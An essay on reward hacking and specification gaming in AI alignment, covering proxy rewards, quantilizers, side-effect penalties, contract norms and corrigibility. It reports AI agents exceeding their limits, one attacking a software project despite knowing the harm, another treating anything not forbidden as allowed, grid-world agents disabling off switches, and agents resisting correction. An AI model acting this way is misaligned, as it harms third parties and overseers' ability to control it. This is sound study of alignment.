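Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, this proxy reward is unhackable, because a higher score never comes with a lower true total. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, even though the other two are worth more to the owner. In general, leaving values out of the proxy is harmless when they can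 never outweigh a difference that the proxy measures.

Restricting the agent's plans can make this condition hold. Suppose every plan the waterworks agent can carry out lowers river quality by at most 0.1, and the town's weight on the river is at most 10. The river can then make a difference of at most 1 between any two plans, so savings alone correctly rank any two plans whose savings differ by more than 1.

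### Why no simplification is safe for every policy

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes every policy, no non-trivial simplification exists. Every unhackable proxy is then either trivial or ranks policies the same way as the true reward.

To see why, take plans A, B and D, worth 10, 14 and 32 to the town, and a proxy that gives 1 point to any plan that saves at least 20. Among these three plans the proxy is a simplification, because it ties A with B and reverses nothing. Now let the agent choose its plan at random, with any probabilities:

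| Policy | Proxy score | Town's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 10 |
| Always B | 0 | 14 |
| Always D | 1 | 32 |
| D 10% of the time, otherwise A | 0.10 | 12.2 |
| D 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.90 | 30.2 |
| D 91% of the time, otherwise A | 0.91 | 30.02 |

The proxy ranks a 10% chance of D above B, since any chance of a point beats none. But the agent picks A the other 90% of the time, so the town would rather have B.

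The same thing happens with any proxy that isn't trivial or equivalent. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later actions usually counting for less. If the agent can shift those frequencies slightly in any direction, some shifts leave the proxy score unchanged and some leave the true reward unchanged. Unless the same shifts do both, some other small shift raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward.

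Ignoring policies with low scores doesn't help, even though a well-trained agent is unlikely to use them. Even among policies that score within a small margin of the best, the agent can shift its frequencies slightly, so the same argument applies. In the table's last two rows, the agent picks D about nine times in ten, and the proxy still gives a higher score to the policy that is worse for the town. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only nearly deterministic policies doesn't help either.

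However, the town loses only 0.18 when the agent moves between those two policies. The town's favourite policy, D, also scores highest on the proxy, so an agent that fully maximised the proxy would choose it. The theorem concerns the ranking of all the policies, which takes more information than finding the best one. Skalse and colleagues use this strict standard because designers can't predict which policies an agent will pass through in training or where it will stop. The standard is too strict for an agent that reliably finds the highest-scoring option, as long as that option is also good for the principal.

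### Simpler rewards for a finite set of policies

A finite set of policies has gaps between its members, and these leave room for simpler rewards. For any finite set with enough variety, Skalse and colleagues prove that some unhackable proxy is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite, by a route that avoids trivial rewards. Before any pair of policies can swap places, the two must tie. At the first change in the ranking, the reward hasn't reversed anything, but it no longer ranks the policies exactly as the true reward did. (The theorem as stated asks for only two policies that behave differently, but two are too few. A proxy can rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them, and with only two policies a tie is trivial.)

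This supports the reply, but it promises designers very little. The simpler reward may differ from the true one by a single tie, and it need not leave out a whole value. Designers can't always choose which distinction to drop, either. Skalse and colleagues examine a machine with two positions that can stay or switch at each step. It has four deterministic policies. Suppose the true reward ranks them, from worst to best, as follows:

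1. go to the first position and remain there
2. stay wherever it starts
3. go to the second position and remain there
4. keep switching.

A reward function can tie either the first two or the last two while keeping the rest of the order, but no reward function can do this for the middle two. In this small world, each possible strict ranking allows a non-trivial tie in exactly two of the six pairs.

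A finite set can also be enormous, since an agent with two possible actions in each of 100 situations has about 10³⁰ deterministic policies. Language models normally pick their words at random from a probability distribution, so the result about policies with adjustable probabilities describes them better.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit the available policies, limit the optimisation or use methods that don't optimise a reward. They also argue that a reward for a narrow task is always hackable relative to people's broad values. But they caution that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause harm. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because the robot would score badly if it neglected the dishes to solve climate change, and a robot is unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes.

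### Choosing at random from plans people trust

Designers can also limit how far an agent departs from ordinary plans. Jessica Taylor proposed a method for this, called quantilization, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work, which was published in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of plans that its designers trust, such as the plans a person might carry out, each weighted by how likely the person is to choose it. It ranks these plans by its proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. At *q* = 1, it imitates the person. As *q* approaches zero, it gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring plan that the person might ever choose.

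The guarantee depends on one fact. If the trusted distribution gives a plan probability *p*, a quantilizer picks that plan with probability at most *p*/*q*. So if a plan can have hidden costs but no hidden benefits,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the trusted distribution.

Suppose the town's engineers might propose any of a thousand plans, all equally likely, with savings evenly spaced from 0.1 to 100. The plan that saves the most has a hidden cost of 1,000, and the others have none. The average hidden cost of the engineers' plans is then 1.

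| How the agent chooses | Average savings | Average hidden cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all the plans | 50.05 | 1 | 49.05 |
| At random from the top 10% | 95.05 | 10 | 85.05 |
| At random from the top 1% | 99.55 | 100 | −0.45 |
| The plan with the highest savings | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The agent in the second row does well without knowing anything about the hidden cost, whether it concerns the river, noise or something nobody has thought of. This is the best case for the reply, because a trusted distribution has replaced a long list of values. Someone still has to set *q*, which requires a rough estimate of how much harm the trusted plans do. The best *q* in this example is about 0.14, but it would be about 0.45 if the hidden cost were ten times as large.

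*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result that, when hidden benefits have an upper limit, no other way of choosing among the trusted plans improves on this guarantee while keeping the same limit on how much it raises any plan's probability. An agent that always takes a single plan can do very badly if that plan carries most of the hidden cost.

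### What the guarantee assumes

Hidden benefits weaken the bound because they can offset hidden costs in the average. Suppose that, of the engineers' 1,000 plans, the 900 that save the least each improve the river in a way worth 10 to the town, and the other 100 each do 90 worth of damage. The hidden effects average zero, but an agent that picks from the top 10% by savings does 90 worth of damage every time. The town's net gain is then about 5, compared with about 50 if the agent chose at random from all the plans. This case is plausible, because the plans that save the least may be the ones that spend money on the river. Carey proves that if hidden costs and hidden benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

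The bound also covers only one choice at a time. If an agent with *q* = 0.1 makes three separate choices, it could make a particular sequence of three plans up to 1,000 times as likely as the engineers would. This does no extra damage if the harm from each plan adds up. It matters when plans that are harmless alone cause harm together, such as three wells that each draw a safe amount of water from the same source. Designers could apply the limit to whole sequences, but they would then need a trusted distribution over sequences. MIRI also lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

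*Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that nobody knows how to write such a distribution down explicitly, and suggests training a model on what people do. Such a model inherits people's unnoticed mistakes. It may also make new ones where it has few examples, and a quantilizer can favour those mistakes if they score well. *Explained Simply Quantilizers* describes a simple approximation, which is to draw several plans from a trusted model and take the best. With ten draws, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it would be with one, so a similar bound holds. But this works only to the extent that the model is trustworthy, and a reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

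An agent told to do well enough might build or hire a maximiser to do the work. MIRI argued that a quantilizer would avoid this if such delegation were very unlikely under its trusted distribution. That was a reasonable assumption about human behaviour in 2015. People now regularly hand tasks to AI agents, so delegation might be common in a distribution learned from their present behaviour unless designers removed it.

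Carey's experiments give some evidence about how quantilizers work in practice, though only on small simulated tasks. Carey trained networks to imitate human players on three of them, then compared quantilizers with pure imitation and with agents that maximised a proxy. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the proxy was how far it leaned forwards, so the maximiser leaned and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser scored points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey assumed the designers did not want.

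Quantilizers beat the maximisers on the true reward in all three tasks, but they clearly beat pure imitation only in the hopping task, and only at *q* = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's networks only approximated the right distribution, and the guarantee doesn't cover such errors. These results suggest that staying close to human behaviour prevents a lot of damage, but it is much less clear whether a quantilizer can add much to what people already do.

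### What a quantilizer gives up

The limit on a quantilizer's harm also limits its usefulness. Suppose a superhuman planner could find an excellent plan that engineers would propose once in a billion attempts. For a quantilizer to choose that plan at least half the time, *q* would have to be two in a billion or less. Even at two in a billion, the bound would allow up to 500 million times the expected harm of the engineers' plans, which is too weak to offer much protection. No value of *q* would let a quantilizer choose a plan that engineers would never propose.

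The bound depends only on how unusual a plan is, and a good plan can be as unusual as a terrible one. Somebody therefore has to judge the plans by the principal's values to allow the good one and exclude the terrible one. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers because they may be easier to redirect when people discover an error in the objective. That is a good reason to use them, but it relies on people noticing the error and being able to correct it.

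### A few commands can have many outcomes

The theorems describe agents whose set of options is limited. In practice, designers usually limit the action space instead, and a small action space can produce a large option set. An agent that can answer only yes or no has two options for one question, but over a million possible sequences of answers for twenty. The cars in the traffic simulations could only speed up or slow down, and larger networks still found a plan that the designers hadn't foreseen.

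The outcome also depends on what the commands lead to. Suppose the waterworks agent can't operate any valves and can only write a report for the town council. If the report recommends plan C and doesn't mention the dirty water, the council may build C. Plan C is therefore in the agent's option set, even though the council would carry it out. A more persuasive agent can get people to carry out a wider range of plans, so its option set may grow while its action space stays the same.

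Advice is safer than direct control because the council can still refuse. How much safer depends on whether the council understands the plan. If it can assess C by itself, it needs little from the agent's value model, but otherwise it relies on the agent to mention whatever matters.

Restrictions can also fail. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside limits that their developers or testers had meant to impose.

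Designers who want a small option set therefore have to restrict outcomes, which requires predicting them. This is easiest when the agent's output goes to a system that people understand completely, and hardest when it goes to people, markets or the internet, because the agent may predict their reactions better than its designers can.

### What the designer has to know

A ban on discharges into the river removes plans C and E from the waterworks agent's options. The agent no longer needs the part of the value model that covers the town's concern for the river, but the designer needed it to write the ban.

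The designer can work with a less exact estimate of the town's weight on the river. When the choice is between B and C, the ban is right if that weight is above 4, whether it is 6 or 9. But the ban treats the river as if no amount of savings could justify harming it. If the town's weight is really 1, C is worth 26 and B only 14, so the ban leaves the town 12 worse off. If the weight is 10 and the agent counts only savings, the town is 24 better off with the ban, because the agent would otherwise choose C.

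A list of permitted plans requires different knowledge from a list of banned ones. The town could allow only A and B because other towns have used similar plans for decades without complaint. This would exclude plan F, which buries waste above the groundwater, even if nobody on the council had ever thought about groundwater. The list works because it is based on long experience, including other people's objections to plans that no longer exist. But if D is new, the list excludes it too, and the town is left with B, worth 14, instead of D, worth 32.

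The trusted distribution in a quantilizer contains values in the same way. Engineers don't propose poisoning the reservoir, so a model of their plans gives such a plan almost no probability, although nobody has written down why. The distribution also contains the engineers' blind spots. If engineers in 1900 gave no thought to how burning coal affects the oceans, a model of their plans would have given coal-fired pumps a high probability.

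Moving this knowledge to the designer means that one set of rules can serve many agents and people can debate the rules openly. Many such rules already exist in building codes and pollution permits. This approach also doesn't depend on the agent giving a value the right weight, which matters because some agents have recognised a harm and gone ahead anyway. The disadvantage is that the designer has to decide before seeing the agent's plans, which in Marklund and colleagues' model can take vastly more information than deciding afterwards. A crude restriction can avoid the need for that extra information, but it excludes good plans along with bad ones.

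### Tasks that suit a restricted agent

Restricting what the agent can do works when people can predict what the permitted plans will do and the best of them is good enough. For example, a railway junction with two switches has four settings, and engineers can check each one. An agent that chooses among the approved settings needs to know only which trains are coming and where they should go.

It also helps if many outcomes are equally good. In the railway model of Cross and colleagues, an objective that disagrees with people about a single setting can lead to the worst one if people regard none as perfect. But if people regard 100 of a junction's 1,024 settings as perfect, an objective that is bound to lead to the worst setting must disagree with them on at least 101, or about 10%. People often have a single favourite outcome in mind, but for a narrow task they may be content with any of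 many outcomes.

The obstacle is what an agent's plans can change, rather than how many plans it has. An agent searching for a proof of a given theorem can choose among countless proofs. But if a reliable program checks each proof, and the system outputs only whether it found a valid one, the outcomes differ in hardly anything else that people care about. Go is similar, as long as the agent's moves affect only a simulated board. In both cases, designers can let a superhuman agent search freely because they have restricted what its search can change.

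The reply is much weaker for a task such as cutting a region's water costs by any lawful means. The law already excludes many harmful plans, but the remaining ones can affect jobs, landscapes, farms and land prices. Designers could allow only familiar plans, and many towns would benefit from a competent choice among those. But if a town wants a plan that no engineer would have thought of, it has to let the agent consider unfamiliar plans, and the designers can't learn from a list of approved plans which unfamiliar ones the town would accept.

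## Instructions that leave everything else unchanged

A limit on what an agent may change can guide it even on plans nobody has seen before, which a list of approved plans can't do. When a town asks for lower running costs at its waterworks, it presumably wants the river, the noise and the view to stay about as they are. An agent that lowered costs within that limit could choose plan D, which saves 32 and harms nothing, even if no engineer had proposed anything like it. The agent would have to know what the town wants to change and recognise changes in everything else, but it wouldn't have to know how much everything else is worth.

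### Two ways to read an instruction's silence

An instruction leaves out nearly everything, and an agent can treat what it leaves out as free to use or as off limits. An agent that maximises savings alone acts as if the town gave the river zero weight, while one that refuses to touch the river acts as if that weight were infinite. Both agents are easy to build because designers don't have to learn how much weight the town really gives the river, but both can get that weight wrong.

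Which one does less damage depends on the weight that both leave out. In the earlier choice between plans B and C, where the weight could be anything from 0 to 10, leaving the river alone was the better guess. If the weight could be at most 5, the town would lose 6.4 on average from always leaving the river alone and 0.4 from always using it.

Some AI agents have treated an action as permitted because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified an attack on those grounds. People usually don't reason this way. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room with a worker whose contract has the same terms. When a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on vases. The worker's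 contract doesn't mention vases either, but she walks around the vase.

### When holding the rest still is enough

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that leaving unmentioned things alone is safe in their model, where an agent divides a limited budget among many values. Let *m* stand for the levels of the values that the proxy mentions, *n* for the levels of the rest, and *n*₀ for the present levels of the rest. The designers give the agent the proxy

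proxy(*m*) = *U*(*m*, *n*₀),

which is the principal's true utility with the unmentioned values fixed where they are now. According to Proposition 2, the proxy equals true utility in every state where *n* = *n*₀. The proof only has to substitute one for the other. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain for the principal, whichever values the designers chose to mention.

In the earlier example of a website that ranks posts, revenue started at 2, engagement at 4, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, a total of 18. An agent that counted only revenue and engagement eventually cut the total to 14.1. If the agent has to keep diversity and well-being at 6, it does best by bringing revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each. Their sum, the proxy, rises from 6 to 7.5, and the total rises by the same amount, to 19.5. The best possible total is 20.

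The proxy has to weigh the mentioned values correctly only while everything else stays the same. Suppose the town would pay for more boat trips on a clean river but not on one that smells. An agent that never changes the river only needs to know what the trips are worth with the river as it is. So the rule also means the agent doesn't have to learn how the mentioned values depend on the others.

Proposition 2 doesn't guarantee a gain of any particular size. To reach the best state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the principal replace the proxy at regular intervals. Each new proxy contains two values, the one that would add the most utility if it got slightly more of the budget and the one that would add the least. The agent keeps the other values unchanged. Under their assumptions about the shape of utility and cost, this process converges on the best state. On the website, the agent would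 first trade diversity for revenue until both were at 4.9, then well-being for engagement until both were at 5.1, bringing the total to within 0.01 of 20. By the end, the designers would have told the agent about all four values, two at a time.

### Deciding what counts as unchanged

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent can hold the other values constant, but concede that this is difficult for a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes". Other researchers have looked for a general measure of change that doesn't require a list of what people value.

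Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build such a measure from a baseline, which is the state they compare the world with, and a deviation *d*, which measures how far the world has moved from it. A number β turns the deviation into a penalty, so at each step the agent receives

reward − β × *d*(actual state, baseline state).

The world also changes by itself, so an agent judged against its starting state, the obvious baseline, may try to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent's reward depended only on reaching a particular square. With two of the three deviation measures they tested, agents took the sushi off the belt, because the customer would change the room irreversibly by eating it. Similarly, a waterworks agent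 might pollute a river that was recovering because a factory upstream had closed.

Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This baseline gives the agent no reason to interfere with the customer, but it can lead the agent to undo its good work. In a second simulation, agents earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that was carrying it to destruction. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back, because it would have broken if they had never acted.

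A stepwise baseline avoided both problems. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized for a change only once and gains nothing by reversing it. The comparison has to include later effects, because a vase that the agent puts on the belt does not break immediately.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing, so an agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if an agent already runs a town's water treatment and stops, untreated water may flow into the river. The agent could then pollute the river almost as much through its own plans and get almost no penalty. As people hand more work to an agent, comparing its actions with inaction rules out less of what they would object to.

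The simplest measure of deviation is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so the agent pays as much for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose relative reachability, which takes an average over every state *x* the world could be in:

*d* = average of max(*R*(baseline, *x*) − *R*(actual, *x*), 0).

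*R* is close to 1 if the agent could reach *x* quickly and 0 if it could never get there. The penalty is larger when an action puts more future states out of reach.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a related method called attainable utility preservation, which considers goals rather than states. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals. *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on goal *i* after taking action *a*. The agent's score for an action is

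reward − λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(nothing),

so it loses points for any action that changes how well it could pursue the auxiliary goals. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

The auxiliary goals in the experiments were random, not a list of what the principal values. Turner and colleagues tested agents in five small grid worlds where they might wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable an off switch, break a vase they had just rescued or block a moving pallet. An ordinary agent did the first three. A planning agent with 30 random goals did none of the five, and as few as five random goals could be enough. Turner and colleagues suggest this works because an agent's abilities to pursue different goals are linked. A crate stuck in a corner gets in the way of most goals that involve the crate, including whatever the designers really wanted.

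The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise lose. An agent using a version that counted only losses disabled its off switch. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that a penalty on all change can also discourage improvements.

The size of the penalty matters too. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a strict ban on irreversible change would forbid this. With a suitable β, the agent breaks the eggs but still walks around a vase on its shortest route. β is therefore a trade-off rate that sets how much of its task the agent will give up to avoid a given amount of change. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty in each simulation and kept the one that did best on a hidden score, which represented the designers' true preferences. The results show that a good β existed,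 but not that designers could have found it without that score.

Turner and colleagues used one default value, λ = 0.67, in all five worlds. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. With λ above 1, their agent never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the simulation and the agent could no longer pursue the auxiliary goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts while the agent is running, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Presumably someone still has to judge which outcomes are undesirable, but that is easier than stating trade-off rates.

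### Whether a measure of change can ignore values

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that any such measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent be useful. He expects a measure with the first two properties, which he calls objectivity and safety, to leave the agent unable to do much that people want. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes his argument from March 2019.

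Shah has illustrated this with board games. If people had cared enormously about remaining better than machines at Go, a program that beat the best human players would have been a catastrophe. A measure that ignores values can't distinguish that world from ours, so it must allow the program in both or forbid it in both.

Daniel Filan, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, argues that any computer that does something important gives off heat that moves the air and alters later weather. It also changes the timing of what people do, and so whom they meet and which children they have. He concludes that a measure that counts a broken vase but not these changes has to describe the world in nearly the same terms that people use to judge it. He suspects that designers who could supply such a description could teach the agent human values directly and do without the measure, though he calls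 this an impression rather than a belief.

Krakovna shares part of this worry. In the real world, she says, most random goals would reward particular arrangements of air molecules. An agent that couldn't perceive air molecules would ignore them, but it might also fail to notice poisonous gas. She accepts that a useful measure may have to depend on values to some extent, but she judges it by whether it is easier to design than a full value model. She mentions a method that uses the state in which the agent finds the world to infer what to protect. For example, an intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have taken care not to break it.

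Krakovna's standard seems the right one here, because a measure can greatly reduce the information an agent needs without being neutral. An agent that knows people care about rivers and vases, but not about the positions of air molecules, still doesn't need to know how much they care. But her example works best for things that people have been able to affect. Nobody had to do anything to keep oxygen in the atmosphere, so its present level is little evidence of how much people value it. The method would help least with things that only an agent with new physical powers could change.

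A designer could also give up some safety. Wei Dai, another participant, thinks attainable utility preservation aims only to prevent catastrophic side effects, because ordinary ones are too complex to capture. Even if the method succeeded, people couldn't safely use an agent built with it to invent a better widget, since the agent might do lesser harm in the process. He thinks they would have to reserve the agent for reducing risks to humanity's survival, where such harm might be worth accepting.

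### When every good plan changes something

Suppose the designers solve these problems and give the agent an accurate list of things to leave alone. To put the river on the list, the town only has to say that the river matters and how to measure its quality, not what it would accept in exchange for dirtier water. The list is sufficient as long as some useful plan leaves everything on it alone.

Now suppose the town wants much larger savings than D can provide, and the agent finds only three new plans that save enough. As before, *w* is the town's weight on the river, *v* is its weight on noise, and each can be anything from 0 to 10.

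| Plan | Savings | River | Noise | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 100 | −6 | −1 | 100 − 6*w* − *v* |
| H | 100 | −1 | −6 | 100 − *w* − 6*v* |
| J | 60 | −1 | −1 | 60 − *w* − *v* |

A rule against any change to the river or the noise level forbids all three plans, so the agent has no way to achieve the larger savings. Yet each plan is better for the town than doing nothing. Even if both weights are 10, J is worth 40 and the other two are worth 30 each.

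The town could instead allow some change. If it tolerates a loss of 1 on each value, only J qualifies, and the agent needs no weights to choose it. If it tolerates a loss of 6 on each value, all three qualify and the choice depends on both weights. G is better than H if the town minds noise more than dirty water. J is the best of the three only if both weights are above 8.

The agent can ignore the weights under the lower tolerance only because someone has already used or guessed them to set the limit. If the town's weight on the river is 1 and its weight on noise is 9, G is worth 85 and J only 50, so the town loses 35 under the lower tolerance. Separate limits of 6 for the river and 1 for noise would let the agent choose G, but the town has to know that it cares much more about noise than about the river to set them.

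A single penalty on total change has the same problem. G and H each change the two values by a total of 7 units, and J by 2. If the penalty per unit is above 30, the agent does nothing. Between 8 and 30 it chooses J, and below 8 it is indifferent between G and H. It doesn't prefer G to H at any penalty, although with weights of 1 and 9 the town would gain 40 more from G. Krakovna and colleagues suggest, as future work, giving different states different weights and learning the weights from human feedback. That might fix the problem, but the weights would be part of a value model.

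A less ambitious instruction can avoid the need for weights. If the town asks for savings of at least 60 with as little change as possible, J is the best choice whatever the weights, because neither of the other plans does less harm to the river or causes less noise. If it asks for 100, the agent has to choose between G and H. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a similar result in economics. An employer may do better by weakening the rewards for easily measured work, because strong rewards draw effort away from work that is hard to measure.

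A useful plan is less likely to leave every value on the list unchanged when the list is longer. If a plan has a 95% chance of leaving each value unchanged, independently of the others, about six plans in a thousand leave all of 100 values unchanged. A planner that compares a million plans would find thousands of these. With 1,000 values, it would almost certainly find none.

Real effects aren't independent, and some follow from the task itself. When the waterworks spends less, a supplier, a power company or the staff receive less. If other people's incomes are on the list, the agent can hardly save anything. One participant in the LessWrong discussion makes the more general point that side effects are hard to distinguish from the consequences of doing what someone asked. A cure for cancer, for example, would change hospital budgets, pensions and the size of the population, and an agent could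 avoid all of these changes only by not curing anyone.

A list of things to leave alone therefore works for modest tasks and for large ones whose effects people can contain. For other large tasks, the list shows which values are at stake but not how to choose between them.

### How norms and law fill the gaps

People routinely follow incomplete instructions without stopping at every change, because they take the missing terms from elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI agent's reward function to a contract. Contracts are almost always incomplete, since nobody can foresee every circumstance and writing terms for all the foreseeable ones would cost too much. Courts and customs supply the missing terms. The worker may have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed if she breaks it, so she acts as if her contract set a penalty for breaking it.

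On this reading of silence, the worker may break the vase only if her community would accept that. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield vary the circumstances to show how much this depends on context. In one version, she can't move all the boxes in time without knocking the vase over. In another, the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, and nobody cares about vases. In a third, the vase is sacred, and the patients themselves believe that breaking it will anger the gods and make recovery less likely. Norms can therefore give an agent some of the trade-off rates that a ban on change leaves out, but the rates differ between communities.

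For that reason, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would rather build an agent that can predict what a community would condemn, and that counts the expected condemnation against an action, than have designers write one community's norms into it. They think writing in those norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Recent language models can often make the prediction, but they may give the expected harm too little weight, as Mythos 5's attack on a real software project showed.

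Law is more explicit than custom, and it settles some trade-offs. A discharge permit limits how much pollution a waterworks may release, and a court that awards damages puts a price on a broken promise. An agent that has to cut costs lawfully is bound by these decisions even if the town doesn't mention them. But many lawful plans would still make residents unhappy, such as a redesign that spoils their view.

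Norms and law are least helpful for plans without precedent. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, cultural norms emerge as people repeatedly deal with one another and discuss what they have done, and courts fill gaps in contracts when a dispute arises. Neither process can give much guidance on a plan until someone has tried something similar. In 1900, the owner of a coal-fired pump could have obeyed every law and offended nobody while adding to the acidity of the oceans.

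An agent can reason by analogy from older cases, which works well when an unfamiliar plan harms something familiar. No court has ruled on a machine that removes oxygen from the atmosphere, but every community condemns suffocating people. Analogy is much less reliable for determining exactly how much of one thing people would give up for another. An agent couldn't learn from old disputes over one mill's effect on one stream how much damage to a whole region's rivers people would accept for much cheaper water, especially if that amount changes as clean rivers become scarce.

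Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people sometimes leave a term open on purpose so that a court or the parties can settle it once they know more. This is a sensible way to handle an unprecedented plan if someone can settle the question before the agent acts. A new reservoir takes years to build, which gives residents time to object and a judge time to stop the work. If an agent can carry out its plan in an afternoon, people have time to object or stop it only if the agent waits.

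## Keeping the principal in control and asking when needed

An agent that waits before acting gives people a chance to tell it about values it doesn't know. If it tells a town what each plan would do to the river and lets the town choose, it doesn't have to know how much money the town would give up for a clean river. The agent starts out knowing a few things about how its principal wants to be treated, and it learns the principal's other preferences when a decision depends on them.

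### What an agent must know to accept correction

The best-known version of this reply is Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). Christiano uses the word broadly, so that a corrigible agent also helps people find out whether they built the right AI. He argues that designers don't have to build in these behaviors separately if the agent acts on its principal's short-term preferences, which include preferences about the agent itself. For example, someone who presses the off switch wants the agent to turn off, so it does.

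Many writers on AI expect an agent to resist its principal's control, because almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to stop people from changing that goal. Christiano thinks an agent guided by its principal's short-term preferences is an exception, since the principal has views on whether the agent should protect its goals, and the agent acts on those views.

According to Christiano, an agent can predict these preferences without a particularly accurate model of what people value. It only has to know that people don't want to be lied to and that they want a machine to stop when they switch it off. The waterworks agent could know nothing about how much the town values the river and still predict that the council would want to hear about the dirty water before anyone built plan C.

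Christiano considers an agent that judges each action by predicting how happy its principal would be with it. If the agent is considering an action precisely because it would mislead the principal, it should easily foresee that the principal would object. Yudkowsky has suggested that such judgements seem easy only to humans. Christiano replies that judging whether a given plan misleads someone is much simpler than devising one that does. He also expects agents to get better at these predictions as they become smarter. If he is right, a more capable agent has more options but doesn't need to start with more preferences, and it is better at applying the ones it has.

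Mythos 5 could explain why its attack on a real software project was harmful, which supports the claim about prediction, but it attacked anyway. Christiano's argument is about an agent that acts on its predictions, and developers don't yet know how to build one reliably. He also limits the argument mostly to situations like those in training. For other situations he relies on adversarial training, in which developers search for cases where the agent fails and train it on them.

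### Whether approximate preferences correct themselves

Christiano argues that an agent with only a rough idea of its principal's preferences still knows that the principal would want that idea to improve. It would therefore ask about what it doesn't know, and when it helps to design its successor, it would try to give the successor a better idea of those preferences than its own. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, because agents that start anywhere near the right preferences move towards them.

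He contrasts this with an agent that pursues its principal's long-term values and accepts correction only because correction usually serves them. Suppose such an agent is sure that the town's weight on the river is between 0 and 1, when the weight is really 10. It calculates that plan C is worth at least 26 and plan B is worth 14. If the council tries to replace C with B, the agent expects the town to lose at least 12, so it has a reason to resist. An agent guided by what the council wants now would make the same mistake about the river but let the council stop it.

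This self-correction can repair an error about the river, but an error in the agent's willingness to accept correction might prevent the repair. Christiano acknowledges that some small changes to an agent's design would take it out of the basin, and that designers have to avoid them.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) argues that designers won't find all such flaws by testing. It compares them to engineers who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They can easily fix the leaks they see, but they can't learn on calm water which parts a storm would break. Similarly, developers test an AI while it has little control over its situation and has thought little about how to improve itself, and both may change.

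An agent that seeks the approval of an imagined overseer may have a hidden flaw. If the agent becomes more intelligent but its picture of the overseer gets no more detailed, it can easily win arguments against that overseer. It can't warn its developers about this flaw unless it has noticed it. The essay concludes that repeated testing and fixing is nearly certain to fail with current methods. That estimate comes from listing flaws that tests might miss and judging roughly how likely each one is, which the essay notes could overstate the risk. The ship comparison is still a good reason not to treat a long run of successful corrections as proof that an agent will accept correction in very different circumstances.

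### The valet and the will

In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Stuart Armstrong argues that a powerful agent can't keep someone in control without knowing most of what that person values. He imagines an ageing billionaire who wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. The billionaire won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could change the will without lying, by putting a few flattering photographs of one grandnephew on top.

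An honest valet would choose a representative selection of photographs, but it is hard to say which selection is representative. If he picks at random, the grandnephew who appears most often gets the most attention. If he picks the same number of each grandnephew, he hides the fact that one of them hardly ever visited. Any selection steers the billionaire's choice, and so does handing over all the albums, because the billionaire will see only the ones he opens first.

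Armstrong suggests that the valet could ask which criteria the billionaire wants to use, but this may not settle the matter. The billionaire might say that he cares only about kindness, while the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. It is then unclear whether the valet should coax him. The billionaire might also be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, although he remembers his prime inaccurately. The valet would then have to choose between serving the man as he is, as he was, or as he imagines he was.

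The valet has even more influence if the billionaire wants to give his money to charity and asks what makes a charity good. The valet could emphasise low administrative costs, animals, health or people close to home. Each of these fits the billionaire's vague ideas but would lead him to different values.

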